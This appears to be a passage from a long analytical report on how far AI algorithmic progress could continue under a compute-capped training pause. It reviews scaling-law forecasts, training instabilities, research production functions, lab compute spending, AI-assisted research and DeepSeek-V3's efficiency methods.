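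The accurate law extended to models about eight times as large, which is roughly a 60-fold increase in compute if parameters and text grow in proportion. Further out, the forecasts became unreliable. Repeating the fit with different samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes produced curves that agreed near the data and diverged beyond it. The estimates of E, the irreducible loss, varied most. At a very large scale the reducible part of the loss becomes small, so comparing two extrapolated curves mostly means comparing two poor estimates of E.

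Lourie and colleagues then tested their method on a question with a known answer. The original Transformer rescaled values after each block, and the field took almost three years to settle on rescaling them before each block instead. They trained more than 1,500 models with at most 134 million parameters, using about as much compute in total as five models with a billion parameters. Rescaling before the block worked better over the tested sizes. When they extended the two curves to larger sizes with a separate E for each, the older design was eventually predicted to do better, but when they assumed the same E for both, the newer design was predicted to remain better.

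The data supported either conclusion, depending on an assumption that small runs could not check. Lourie and colleagues still chose the correct design, because it performed better at sizes close to those tested and was easier to tune at every size. Such judgements can guide a developer during a pause, but they depend partly on knowing which warning signs matter, and the researchers already knew the answer to their test case.

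### Choosing data and predicting benchmark scores

Better training data is harder to test than a new architecture or optimiser. Models with the same loss tend to have the same capabilities only if they learned from the same text. A developer that changes the text has to compare benchmark scores instead of loss, but small models often score little better than chance on benchmarks. Lourie and colleagues exclude data research from their method for this reason.

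Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how often small training runs correctly predict which of two datasets is better. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets, with three random starting points for each combination, for a total of 1,050 models. For each of the 300 pairs of datasets, they checked whether the one that did better in small models also did better at 1 billion parameters, judged by the average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

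Models with 150 million parameters picked the better of two datasets about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, using roughly one forty-fourth of the compute of the 1-billion-parameter models. Eight methods of fitting scaling laws to models of several sizes did no better for the same compute, even though the ranking of two datasets often changed as models grew. Noise explains some of the errors, since scores for the same dataset at 1 billion parameters could have a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points.

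A success rate of 80 per cent would slow progress but not stop it. If every choice between two datasets mattered equally, a developer that chose correctly 80 per cent of the time would get 60 per cent of the benefit of choosing perfectly rather than at random. The true figure is probably higher, because datasets of nearly equal quality are the hardest to rank, and mixing them up does the least harm. However, choosing the best of 25 datasets is harder than choosing the better of two.

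The choice of measure also matters. Small models rarely write correct programs, so their scores on coding tests contain almost no information. Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability that a small model assigned to the correct answer. With this measure, they could predict the better dataset for two coding benchmarks about 80 per cent of the time. For two mathematics benchmarks, predictions from the small runs remained little better than guessing even with this measure.

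Forecasts of benchmark scores are even less reliable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data on how these scores change with pretraining loss. Only 39 per cent of cases closely followed a linear scaling law, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. If a pause capped measured capability, developers would need such forecasts to know before a run whether the model would exceed the limit.

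The Qwen team found similar disagreements between loss and benchmark scores in 2026. It gave a model progressively larger tables for looking up short sequences of tokens. Loss fell at every step, from 1.585 without the tables to 1.526 with the largest, so a developer that looked only at loss would have kept enlarging them. But the score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 32.5 to 37.4 per cent with the smallest tables and then fell to 35.3 per cent with the largest.

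Some faults became visible only after post-training. To reduce memory traffic, the team tried having each block of the network read only two of the four parallel streams of information. Pretraining loss and benchmark scores hardly changed, but quality was clearly worse after post-training, so the team abandoned the idea. The team also tried removing the position encoding from some layers. The model seemed unaffected until post-training, when it became much more likely to produce text without ever stopping. These failures did not depend on model size, so a developer could find them during a pause by taking test models through every later stage of training, though this would take more compute.

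### Failures that appear in large runs

A more basic difficulty, according to people who train frontier models, is that some ideas look good in small runs and fail in large ones. Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has remarked on this, and Sholto Douglas, then at Google DeepMind, described it more fully in a 2024 podcast interview. Douglas said that researchers test long lists of ideas at increasing scale but never know whether a trend will hold, and that some changes that help small models hurt large ones. He gave this as a reason to keep training big models, because a laboratory that only improves efficiency at one size may drift towards methods that do not scale. A cap would remove this source of information. Neither researcher gave figures for how often ideas fail, and public experiments cannot supply them, because companies seldom publish their failures.

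Training instability is the best-documented problem of this kind. Each attention head compares a query for the current token with the stored key for each earlier token:

z = (q · k) / √d

where q and k are lists of d numbers. The result z, called an attention logit, determines how much weight the earlier token receives. If the logits become very large, nearly all the weight goes to a single token and the layer stops learning properly. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes the usual course: the largest logit grows steadily, often almost in a straight line, and the corrections to the parameters begin to spike. That paper's own experiments ruled this out as an explanation for Muon's behaviour at the size tested, so a researcher working only at that size might never have met the problem.

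When Moonshot scaled up the Muon optimizer for Kimi K2, the largest attention logits in a test model quickly passed 1,000. The test model had 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active for each token. Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, checks the largest logit in each attention head after every update and, if it exceeds a threshold, shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys. For instance, if the threshold is 100 and the largest logit is 400, QK-Clip can halve both sets of weights, which brings the logit down to 100. Moonshot then trained the full model without any spikes in the loss.

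Training Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training the test model took much less. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore not have stopped Moonshot from finding the fault or testing the fix. The case is evidence that a training recipe that works in small models can fail in larger ones, but it does not show that such failures appear only at the frontier.

Researchers have since used QK-Clip in other kinds of model. *DriveZero* (2026) reports that the training loss of a vision model for self-driving cars spiked without QK-Clip and stayed smooth with it, at a threshold of 1,000. However, large logits can be harmless. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports logits of about 4,800 in a finished model with 7 billion parameters. That model did not need clipping because the logits stayed almost constant during further training. Researchers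 therefore have to track how the logits change as well as how large they are.

Hardware faults also become more frequent in large runs. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100 chips would stop about once every three weeks, and one of 100,000 chips about every half hour. A company that has used only small clusters will not have practised saving and restarting training runs that often, and its software may contain faults that rarely matter on fewer machines.

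These problems depend on the number of chips, not directly on training compute. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would need about 29 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so a developer capped at that amount could test the cluster for weeks without breaking the rule. It could not discover faults that take several months of continuous training to develop, or faults that arise when a still larger cluster runs for as long as a bigger model would need.

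### Reproducing instabilities in small models

Researchers can make small models fail in the same way as large ones. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) started from two faults that other teams had found in large models. The first was the growth of attention logits, which had disrupted training of a 22-billion-parameter vision model. The second was a drift in the values from which the model calculates next-token probabilities, which can become extremely negative.

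Both faults appeared in small models when the researchers raised the learning rate, the second in a model with only 2.4 million parameters. The method works for attention logits because training fails at lower learning rates in larger models, so a small model at an unusually high learning rate can behave like a large one at a normal rate. Remedies that other teams had used in large models also worked in the small ones. For example, rescaling the queries and keys before comparing them allowed Wortsman and colleagues to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters at a learning rate of 0.3, far above the usual range.

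"Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities" used smaller runs to predict that a larger one would fail. In its experiments, every run whose largest attention logit exceeded about 10,000 broke down. A curve fitted to the largest logit at each model size implied that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would pass that level at a learning rate of 0.01. When trained at that rate, the model failed as predicted, with a largest logit close to the forecast.

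The researchers also found a third problem, which was new to them. As models grew, the gradients, which determine how each parameter changes, shrank toward a tiny constant that the AdamW optimizer adds to avoid dividing by zero. If the gradients fell below that constant, the parameters would hardly move. Lowering the constant from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model at a high learning rate. Researchers can therefore find some unknown faults by tracking internal measurements across small models, without waiting for a large run to fail.

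The Qwen team now uses this approach to design its models, training moderately sized ones at four times the best learning rate and requiring each new recipe to be at least as stable as the previous one. The old architecture often produced spikes in this test, while the new one stayed stable. The full run then finished without a loss spike, and the team did not need QK-Clip. This is good evidence that the test is useful, though we can't tell from one smooth run how many faults it would miss. Wortsman and colleagues studied failures that build up slowly, and did not try to reproduce sudden spikes from which training often recovers. Raising the learning rate also can't reproduce hardware faults or flaws in the data.

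### How close a confirming run has to be

In published tests, small training runs have successfully predicted larger ones across very different gaps in compute. The third column below compares the compute of the final model with that of the largest models used to make the forecast. The entries for the 2026 work by Lourie and colleagues and for Qiu and colleagues are based on the assumption that training text grew in proportion to parameters.

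| Test | What researchers predicted | Increase in compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Loss of an unchanged recipe | 10,000× | Accurate |
| Lourie and colleagues | Loss of an unchanged recipe | About 60× | Accurate, but unreliable further out |
| Qiu and colleagues | Good settings for four optimisers | About 54× | Close to the best settings |
| Tian and colleagues | Saving from a mixture-of-experts design | About 30× | Forecast of 7× confirmed |
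| Magnusson and colleagues | Better of two datasets | About 44× | Right about 80 per cent of the time |

How far a small-run result can be extrapolated depends strongly on the size of the gain. Suppose the old method's exponent is 0.050 and the new method's could be as low as 0.047. A measured gain of G could then disappear after compute has grown by a factor of G^(0.050/0.003). A gain of 1.2× could vanish after a 21-fold increase, and a gain of 1.5× after about an 860-fold increase. A gain of 2× would survive even a 10,000-fold increase. This slope error is only illustrative, but large gains need much less confirmation than small ones.

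Some improvements hardly need testing in a large run. Faster code for the same calculation requires a check that the results match and a test on enough chips. Hyperparameters transfer well, and large models tolerate moderate errors in them. An architecture or optimiser is also a fairly safe choice if it halves the compute needed at several well-tuned model sizes, shows no sign of losing its advantage as models grow, and has passed a stress test.

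Developers need to confirm small gains with a run within about a factor of 10 or 20 of the final run's compute. They need to test new data at the largest feasible size, preferably after post-training, and should still expect to make some wrong choices. Testing reinforcement learning methods requires a base model capable enough to learn from them. One participant in an online discussion guessed that frontier developers normally test new methods within a factor of 100 of the final run's compute, but had no inside knowledge.

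If a pause capped training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, a first run of 10²⁷ FLOP afterward would be ten times larger than the largest permitted test, which is close enough for tests to confirm most of the gains that developers now rely on. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would be a hundred times larger, and many small gains would be in doubt. If the pause also limited experiments to 10²² FLOP, even a return to 10²⁶ FLOP would require a 10,000-fold extrapolation, and developers could safely use only large or very predictable gains immediately.

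The developer could take that risk in stages, resuming with runs of 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP and discarding the methods that failed before training larger models. If predictions made during the pause were poor, the algorithmic overhang would therefore be smaller than it had appeared and take longer to use, but the methods that did scale would still be available.

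## What researchers could do with experiments during a pause

If a pause capped only the largest training runs, laboratories would keep their researchers and chips and could run as many smaller experiments as the chips allowed. The speed of algorithmic progress would then depend on how far extra people, extra trials and help from AI could make up for the missing large runs. Economists study such questions with a production function, a formula that gives the output from each combination of inputs. Here the output is better methods, and the inputs are research labour and experiment compute.

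### Labour and compute as inputs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the rate at which methods improve as

dA/dt = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ

where A is again the efficiency of the methods, K is experiment compute, L is research labour and θ is a constant. The function F combines the two inputs into a single quantity, research effort. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect later ones. If φ is 0.5, a fourfold rise in A halves the percentage growth rate unless effort rises too, because ideas have become harder to find. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work: if it is 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the pace.

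For F they use a function with constant elasticity of substitution:

F(K, L) = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ sets the weight on compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, so researchers short of chips could, for instance, design experiments more carefully and run fewer of them. If σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and extra researchers mostly produce ideas that nobody has the compute to test.

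Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of each input and γ is 0.5. If it adds labour but no compute, its research effort grows as follows.

| σ | Relationship | Ten times the labour | A hundred times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Substitutes | 4.3× | 30× |
| 1 | Borderline | 3.2× | 10× |
| 0.5 | Complements | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 0 | Perfect complements | 1× | 1× |

When σ is 0.5, a laboratory can at most double its effort by hiring alone. Increasing both inputs tenfold increases effort tenfold in every row.

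### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of people and chips for the research it wanted to do. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, such a company uses more compute per person, and the size of the shift reveals σ:

ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r)

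where w is the wage and r the price of compute. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from financial statements and job postings, and compute prices from the rental rates of the chips each company probably used. This gave 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

In this baseline model, σ is 2.58, with a standard error of about 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. Labour and compute would then be strong substitutes. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over the decade, and the companies responded by using far more compute per person.

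Their other model starts from the observation that larger frontier models need larger experiments. It replaces K with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford,

n = xK/C

where C is the training compute of the frontier model and x describes how well researchers can extrapolate. If a test at one thousandth of frontier size is good enough, x is 1,000. In this frontier-experiments model σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.42. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so people and experiments would be close to perfect complements. The price of a calculation fell, but the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as one would expect if researchers could not do without the experiments.

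Both results are uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the baseline estimate fell to 0.89, which would make the inputs weak complements, although they describe this estimate as similar to their main result. They also had no direct figures for experiment compute, so they took a press report's 1:3 ratio of research to training compute at OpenAI in 2024 and applied it to every company and year. In the frontier-experiments model, this makes the number of experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Training compute also appears on both sides of that model's equation, which helps explain why the model accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in the data.

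### When the frontier stops growing

Whitfill and Wu asked whether AI could improve itself rapidly with a fixed stock of chips. Strong complementarity is a reason to expect a slowdown in that case. It has nearly the opposite implication for a cap on the largest run, because the cap holds C constant while K can still grow.

If frontier training compute grows by 4.2× a year and compute per dollar improves by 1.3× a year, the cost of an experiment at a given fraction of frontier size rises by about 3.2× a year. Once a pause freezes the frontier, the same experiment gets about 23 per cent cheaper each year.

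Suppose a laboratory's experiment compute triples every year and its research labour doubles over two years, with σ at 0.5 and equal weights as before. If the frontier keeps growing by 4.2× a year, the number of near-frontier experiments halves in those two years, and research effort falls by about 19 per cent despite the extra labour. If a cap on single runs freezes the frontier, the number of experiments rises ninefold and effort more than triples. In the baseline model, effort grows about fivefold whether or not the frontier is frozen, because C does not appear in the formula.

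However, both models use the same value of A for runs of every size, so they leave out methods that work only above the cap. Whitfill and Wu say that algorithms suited to GPT-2 might be bad for GPT-4, and suggest that a fuller model could treat this as depreciation of A. A pause would postpone that depreciation, and much of it might happen at once when larger runs resumed.

The right value of C also depends on what the developer is preparing for. A company that wants to train the best model it can under the cap needs experiments close to the cap. A company planning a run a hundred times larger than the cap once the pause ends has to extrapolate at least a hundredfold from every experiment it is allowed to run. More experiments would help the first company a lot and the second much less.

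### How laboratories divide their compute

Final training runs use a small part of laboratories' research and development compute. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on compute for serving users. OpenAI classed $3 billion of the $5 billion as training and an estimated $2 billion as research, but it is unclear how the company separates the two.

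*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The last column below shows how much more compute each company would have for the rest of its research and development if it cancelled all its final training runs.

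| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Increase for other R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 11% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 29% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 14% |

The rest of the money went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models the companies never released. The shares are rough. About 40 per cent of MiniMax's estimated training compute went into one video model, and Denain and Wu could say only that its run probably cost between $5 million and $51 million. They also measured spending rather than operations, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do because jobs fail and researchers stop to debug them.

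Whitfill and Wu assumed a 1:3 ratio of experiments to frontier training. The true ratio may have been many times higher, since OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development as on final runs. Such an error would change their estimate of σ only if the true ratio drifted over the decade.

Newer disclosures are less complete. In September 2026 Anthropic published a snapshot of its compute use. In the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work took about 6 per cent of its research and development compute and AI-driven research took about 12 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Neither number separates experiments from final training runs.

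In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published for the AI Futures Project, Larsen and Dean (2026) give a fuller breakdown, but only to illustrate the kind of audited disclosure they want from companies. In their example, 64 per cent of compute goes to research that makes models more capable, 19 per cent to customers, 4 per cent to systems that check for misuse and 4 per cent to other research, while 7 per cent sits idle. The first category includes final training runs, so even a real disclosure in this form would not show how much compute goes to experiments alone.

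### What a cancelled run would pay for

Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4.5 indicate how much compute a cancelled frontier run could free for experiments. OpenAI probably trained that model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. A run with 60,000 chips for 120 days would use about 173 million chip-hours, worth about $350 million at $2 per chip-hour. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the chips would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

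The table divides that amount among the kinds of test described earlier. A pair of ladders compares an old method with a new one at four sizes from 10²⁰ to 10²³ FLOP, and includes tuning both methods' settings.

| Use of the compute | FLOP for each | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A hundred H100s for a month | 10²³ | About 2,500 |
| A pair of ladders | 3.5 × 10²³ | About 700 |
| The ladders and two confirming runs at 10²⁴ | 2.35 × 10²⁴ | About 100 |
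| The ladders and two confirming runs at 10²⁵ | 2.035 × 10²⁵ | About 12 |

If the experiments used the chips only half as efficiently as the final run, all these numbers would halve. Even so, one cancelled run could supply enough compute for more month-long trials than most research groups will ever conduct. It would supply enough for far fewer of the tests close to frontier size that developers need to confirm small gains.

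These large numbers look less impressive beside what the laboratories already do. If OpenAI's 2024 division still held, cancelling its final runs would give its other research only 11 per cent more compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × K^0.45

In the borderline case where σ equals 1, increasing compute by 11 per cent with labour unchanged would speed up progress by about 5 per cent.

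Ordinary growth in the supply of chips matters more than the compute freed by cancelling a training run. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute at $9 billion for 2025, up 80 per cent in a year. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If companies kept buying chips at anything like this rate during a pause, the cancelled run would soon account for only a small part of the increase in compute available for experiments, though it would account for almost all of it if they stopped buying.

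### Competition under a cap

A cap would also change which kinds of research benefit a company most. Its rivals could do training runs just as large, so it could stay ahead only through better methods, data and post-training.

Laboratories already treat such knowledge as valuable. METR, which spent eleven weeks studying research at Anthropic in 2026, disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic says the redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A pause would make such secrets more valuable, because a leader barred from building a bigger model would be easier to catch. Denain and Wu point out that companies behind the frontier can skip much costly exploration if they learn what worked for the leaders.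 More secrecy would protect the leader, but it would also slow the field by forcing laboratories to repeat one another's experiments.

The incentive is weaker under a complete halt on new frontier models, because a company can't profit from an improvement in pretraining until the halt ends and may prefer to use its chips to serve customers. Methods that make existing models cheaper to run would still save money immediately.

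Barnett expects strict caps to shift researchers towards innovations that take less compute to develop. This would require compute for experiments to be scarce, as it would be under a limit on total research compute. A cap on single training runs would at first leave more compute for experiments, so researchers would have less reason to conserve it. Compute could still become scarce if investors paid for fewer chips because companies could no longer promise larger models.

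How well laboratories would cope with scarce compute again depends on σ. At the baseline estimate of 2.58, if compute doubled in price relative to wages, a laboratory would use only about a sixth as much compute per researcher, and people would make up much of the difference. If σ were near zero, the laboratory would use almost as much compute per researcher as before and could do less research for the same money.

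### AI systems as research labour

Existing models would keep working during a pause, and laboratories already use them to write code, run experiments and analyse results. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026). The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says such figures would probably change if developers coordinated to slow frontier development.

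To include AI in the production function, Whitfill and Wu count human researchers and AI systems together:

L = H + A × K_inf / c

H is the number of people, K_inf is the compute available for running models, and c is the compute needed to run an AI system equal to one researcher at baseline efficiency. Better methods therefore also increase the supply of labour. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers might have enough chips to run the equivalent of 1,000 more. If efficiency rises fourfold, the same chips run the equivalent of 4,000, and total labour grows 2.5 times. If experiment compute stays fixed and labour and compute have equal weights, research effort rises by 67 per cent when σ is 2 and by 43 per cent when σ is 0.5. How easily labour and compute substitute for each other thus matters much less for a moderate increase in labour than for the hundredfold increases people imagine in an intelligence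 explosion.

The example assumes that training and running models become more efficient at the same rate, which may not happen, and that AI can do everything a researcher does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology. Each unit of compute yields more AI research labour, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. Research tasks are complements in that model, so the tasks left to people limit how much AI labour on the others can achieve. Under a complete halt on new frontier models, laboratories could run more copies of their existing systems, but those systems could take on new tasks only as far as post-training and better tools allowed. The paper's model leaves out experiment compute, so it cannot show how much the extra labour would achieve with a limited number of trials.

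METR's study of Anthropic gives the most detailed evidence so far about AI's effect on the pace of research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

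Tadepalli argues that METR's attribution gives too little weight to experiment compute, which is distinct from training compute. When AI makes researchers more productive, a laboratory has a strong reason to buy more compute for testing their ideas. Tadepalli calculates that this growth in experiment compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. In the formula above, doubling the pace of progress would take about 3.5 times as much research labour if compute stayed the same, but only twice as much if compute also doubled.

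Davidson inferred from METR's findings that additional labour had doubled the pace of progress without running into a compute bottleneck. That inference is weaker if experiment compute grew at the same time, because the doubling would then reflect both inputs. This matters for the design of a pause, because a cap on single training runs would let laboratories keep adding both, whereas with a limit on research compute, any further speedup would have to come from AI labour alone.

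Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in October 2026 in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The laboratory attributed one new model's unusually high score partly to more compute. In an interview that The News International covered in late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. This change of tone is weak evidence of a change in pace, because the October finding rested on an internal index of capability, while Kavukcuoglu gave a general judgement.

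OpenAI expects more from AI research labour. Its essay on perplexity raised the possibility that AI could bring a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it already has in mathematics. But researchers check results differently in the two fields. A computer can verify a finished proof with little compute, and the proof then needs no further testing. To test a proposed optimiser, researchers have to train models with it, including fairly large ones if a developer wants to use it in a frontier run. A thousand AI systems could propose a thousand optimisers in a day, but comparing them all with the old method, each on a pair of ladders, would take 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than the GPT-4.5-sized run in the earlier example.

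AI could ease this constraint by choosing better experiments. If it discarded 90 per cent of the weak ideas before anyone trained a model, the same chips would test a much better selection. It might also learn to predict the results of large runs from smaller ones, which would raise x in the formula for n. A tenfold rise in x would have the same effect as ten times the experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu treat x as constant, assuming that AI extrapolates no better than people, and their data end before AI made much difference to research. Better extrapolation would matter most to a laboratory preparing for larger runs after a pause, because the laboratory could not test its predictions above the cap until the pause ended.

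## What laboratories with restricted compute have achieved

No government has imposed a frontier training pause, so the closest evidence comes from laboratories that had less compute than their rivals. US export controls have limited Chinese companies' access to the best AI chips since 2022, and OpenAI twice stopped some of its own training in 2026. The Chinese laboratories have come within a few months of the frontier. However, they were following leaders who kept advancing, and a pause that applied to every laboratory would leave them no such leader to follow.

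### How DeepSeek-V3 saved compute

DeepSeek trained V3 in late 2024 on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 export rules. The H800 does arithmetic about as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million chip-hours for the final run, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Josephson compares this with the 30.84 million H100 hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier. The table adds estimates of training compute from the 6ND approximation, where N counts only the parameters that each model uses for a given token.

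| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 2.79 million | 30.84 million |
| Operations per chip per second | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ |

V3's training run used about one eleventh as many operations and chip-hours as the other run. Each chip performed roughly the same number of useful operations per second in both runs, so almost all of the saving in chip-hours came from doing fewer operations.

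The mixture-of-experts design made this possible. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but in most layers a token passes through only 8 of 256 experts, plus one that all tokens share. Such a model can fail if its router sends most tokens to a few experts, leaving the rest to learn little. The usual remedy is to add a penalty to the loss for uneven use, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusted a routing bias for each expert after every training step, making overloaded experts slightly less likely to receive tokens and underused ones slightly more likely.

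DeepSeek trained V3 at low precision, doing most of the heavy arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. In tests on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit result. But V3's chips still did no more useful work per second than Meta's. Experts on different machines have to exchange a lot of data, and without special scheduling this would have taken about as long as the computation. The faster arithmetic probably did more to make up for the time lost to that traffic and to the H800's slow links than to reduce the total cost of training.

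The third method, latent attention, mainly saves memory when the model generates text. An ordinary design with V3's 128 attention heads would store 32,768 numbers per layer for each earlier token. V3 stores 576, from which it can reconstruct the keys and values it needs. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports a saving of up to 93.3 per cent in DeepSeek's models, which is less than this comparison implies, presumably because its baseline stores less. Latent attention makes V3 much cheaper to serve but contributed little to the elevenfold saving in training.

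*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) treats the factor of 11 as a rough compute-equivalent gain and warns that the two runs also differed in chips and other methods. The models also performed differently in DeepSeek's own tests. V3's base model scored 61.6 against Llama's 49.0 on difficult mathematics problems and 65.2 against 54.9 on a programming benchmark, but Llama predicted general text slightly better. DeepSeek had increased the share of mathematics and code in its training text, which probably explains part of V3's lead in those subjects.

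Llama 3.1 405B was also easy to beat on efficiency, because Meta chose a dense design. The leading closed models were harder to match. DeepSeek judged V3 comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal analysis of scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, places V3 level with Claude 3 Opus and 9.8 months behind the closed frontier.

### What DeepSeek needed to test

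Josephson concludes from DeepSeek-V3 that better methods can advance capability even when hardware is limited, and that the methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale. DeepSeek did not need frontier-sized runs to develop those methods, so the second conclusion is not evidence against progress during a pause.

DeepSeek tested its load-balancing method on a model with 16 billion parameters and another with 229 billion. The larger test took about 7 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 2 per cent of the compute used in the final run. DeepSeek also tested multi-token prediction at similar sizes. Most benchmark scores improved in both models, but each method raised the smaller model's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU and lowered the larger model's by about a point. DeepSeek adopted both methods without testing them closer to full size.

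DeepSeek found one fault that worsens with scale by testing the chips' arithmetic, without training a model. When H800 chips add up long lists of 8-bit products, they keep too few digits of the running total, and the error grows in wider models because they need longer sums. Multiplying two random matrices, with 4,096 products in each sum, produced errors of up to nearly 2 per cent. DeepSeek fixed this by moving the partial total into a more precise format after every 128 products.

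A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would have permitted all of these tests and the final run. V3 is therefore good evidence that researchers can find and confirm valuable improvements well below such a cap. It is weaker evidence about a limit on total research compute, because the 2.788 million hours exclude DeepSeek's earlier research and trial runs, and Barnett's catalogue includes only the research and runs that the company published.

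### The gap in late 2026

By late 2026 the best Chinese models were closer to the frontier than V3 had been, by most measures. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each major open-weight model, meaning one with downloadable parameters, with the first publicly available closed model that had matched its score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its parameters were released on 4 November, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3 at its release and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and its lag had grown to 93 days simply because time had passed.

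Other measures give a wider gap. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of many benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private results may be more accurate, since developers cannot train for them. Raschka also points out that the closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

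The gap is a poor measure of how much chip restrictions slow laboratories. Amazon can buy any chip it wants, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind at release, almost three times as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The gap also reveals little about progress at low compute, because the restricted laboratories may not have used much less compute per run than the leaders. Suppose a follower trains with 1/k of the leader's compute, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year. If the follower learns every new method at once, it matches the leader after

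log k / log r years.

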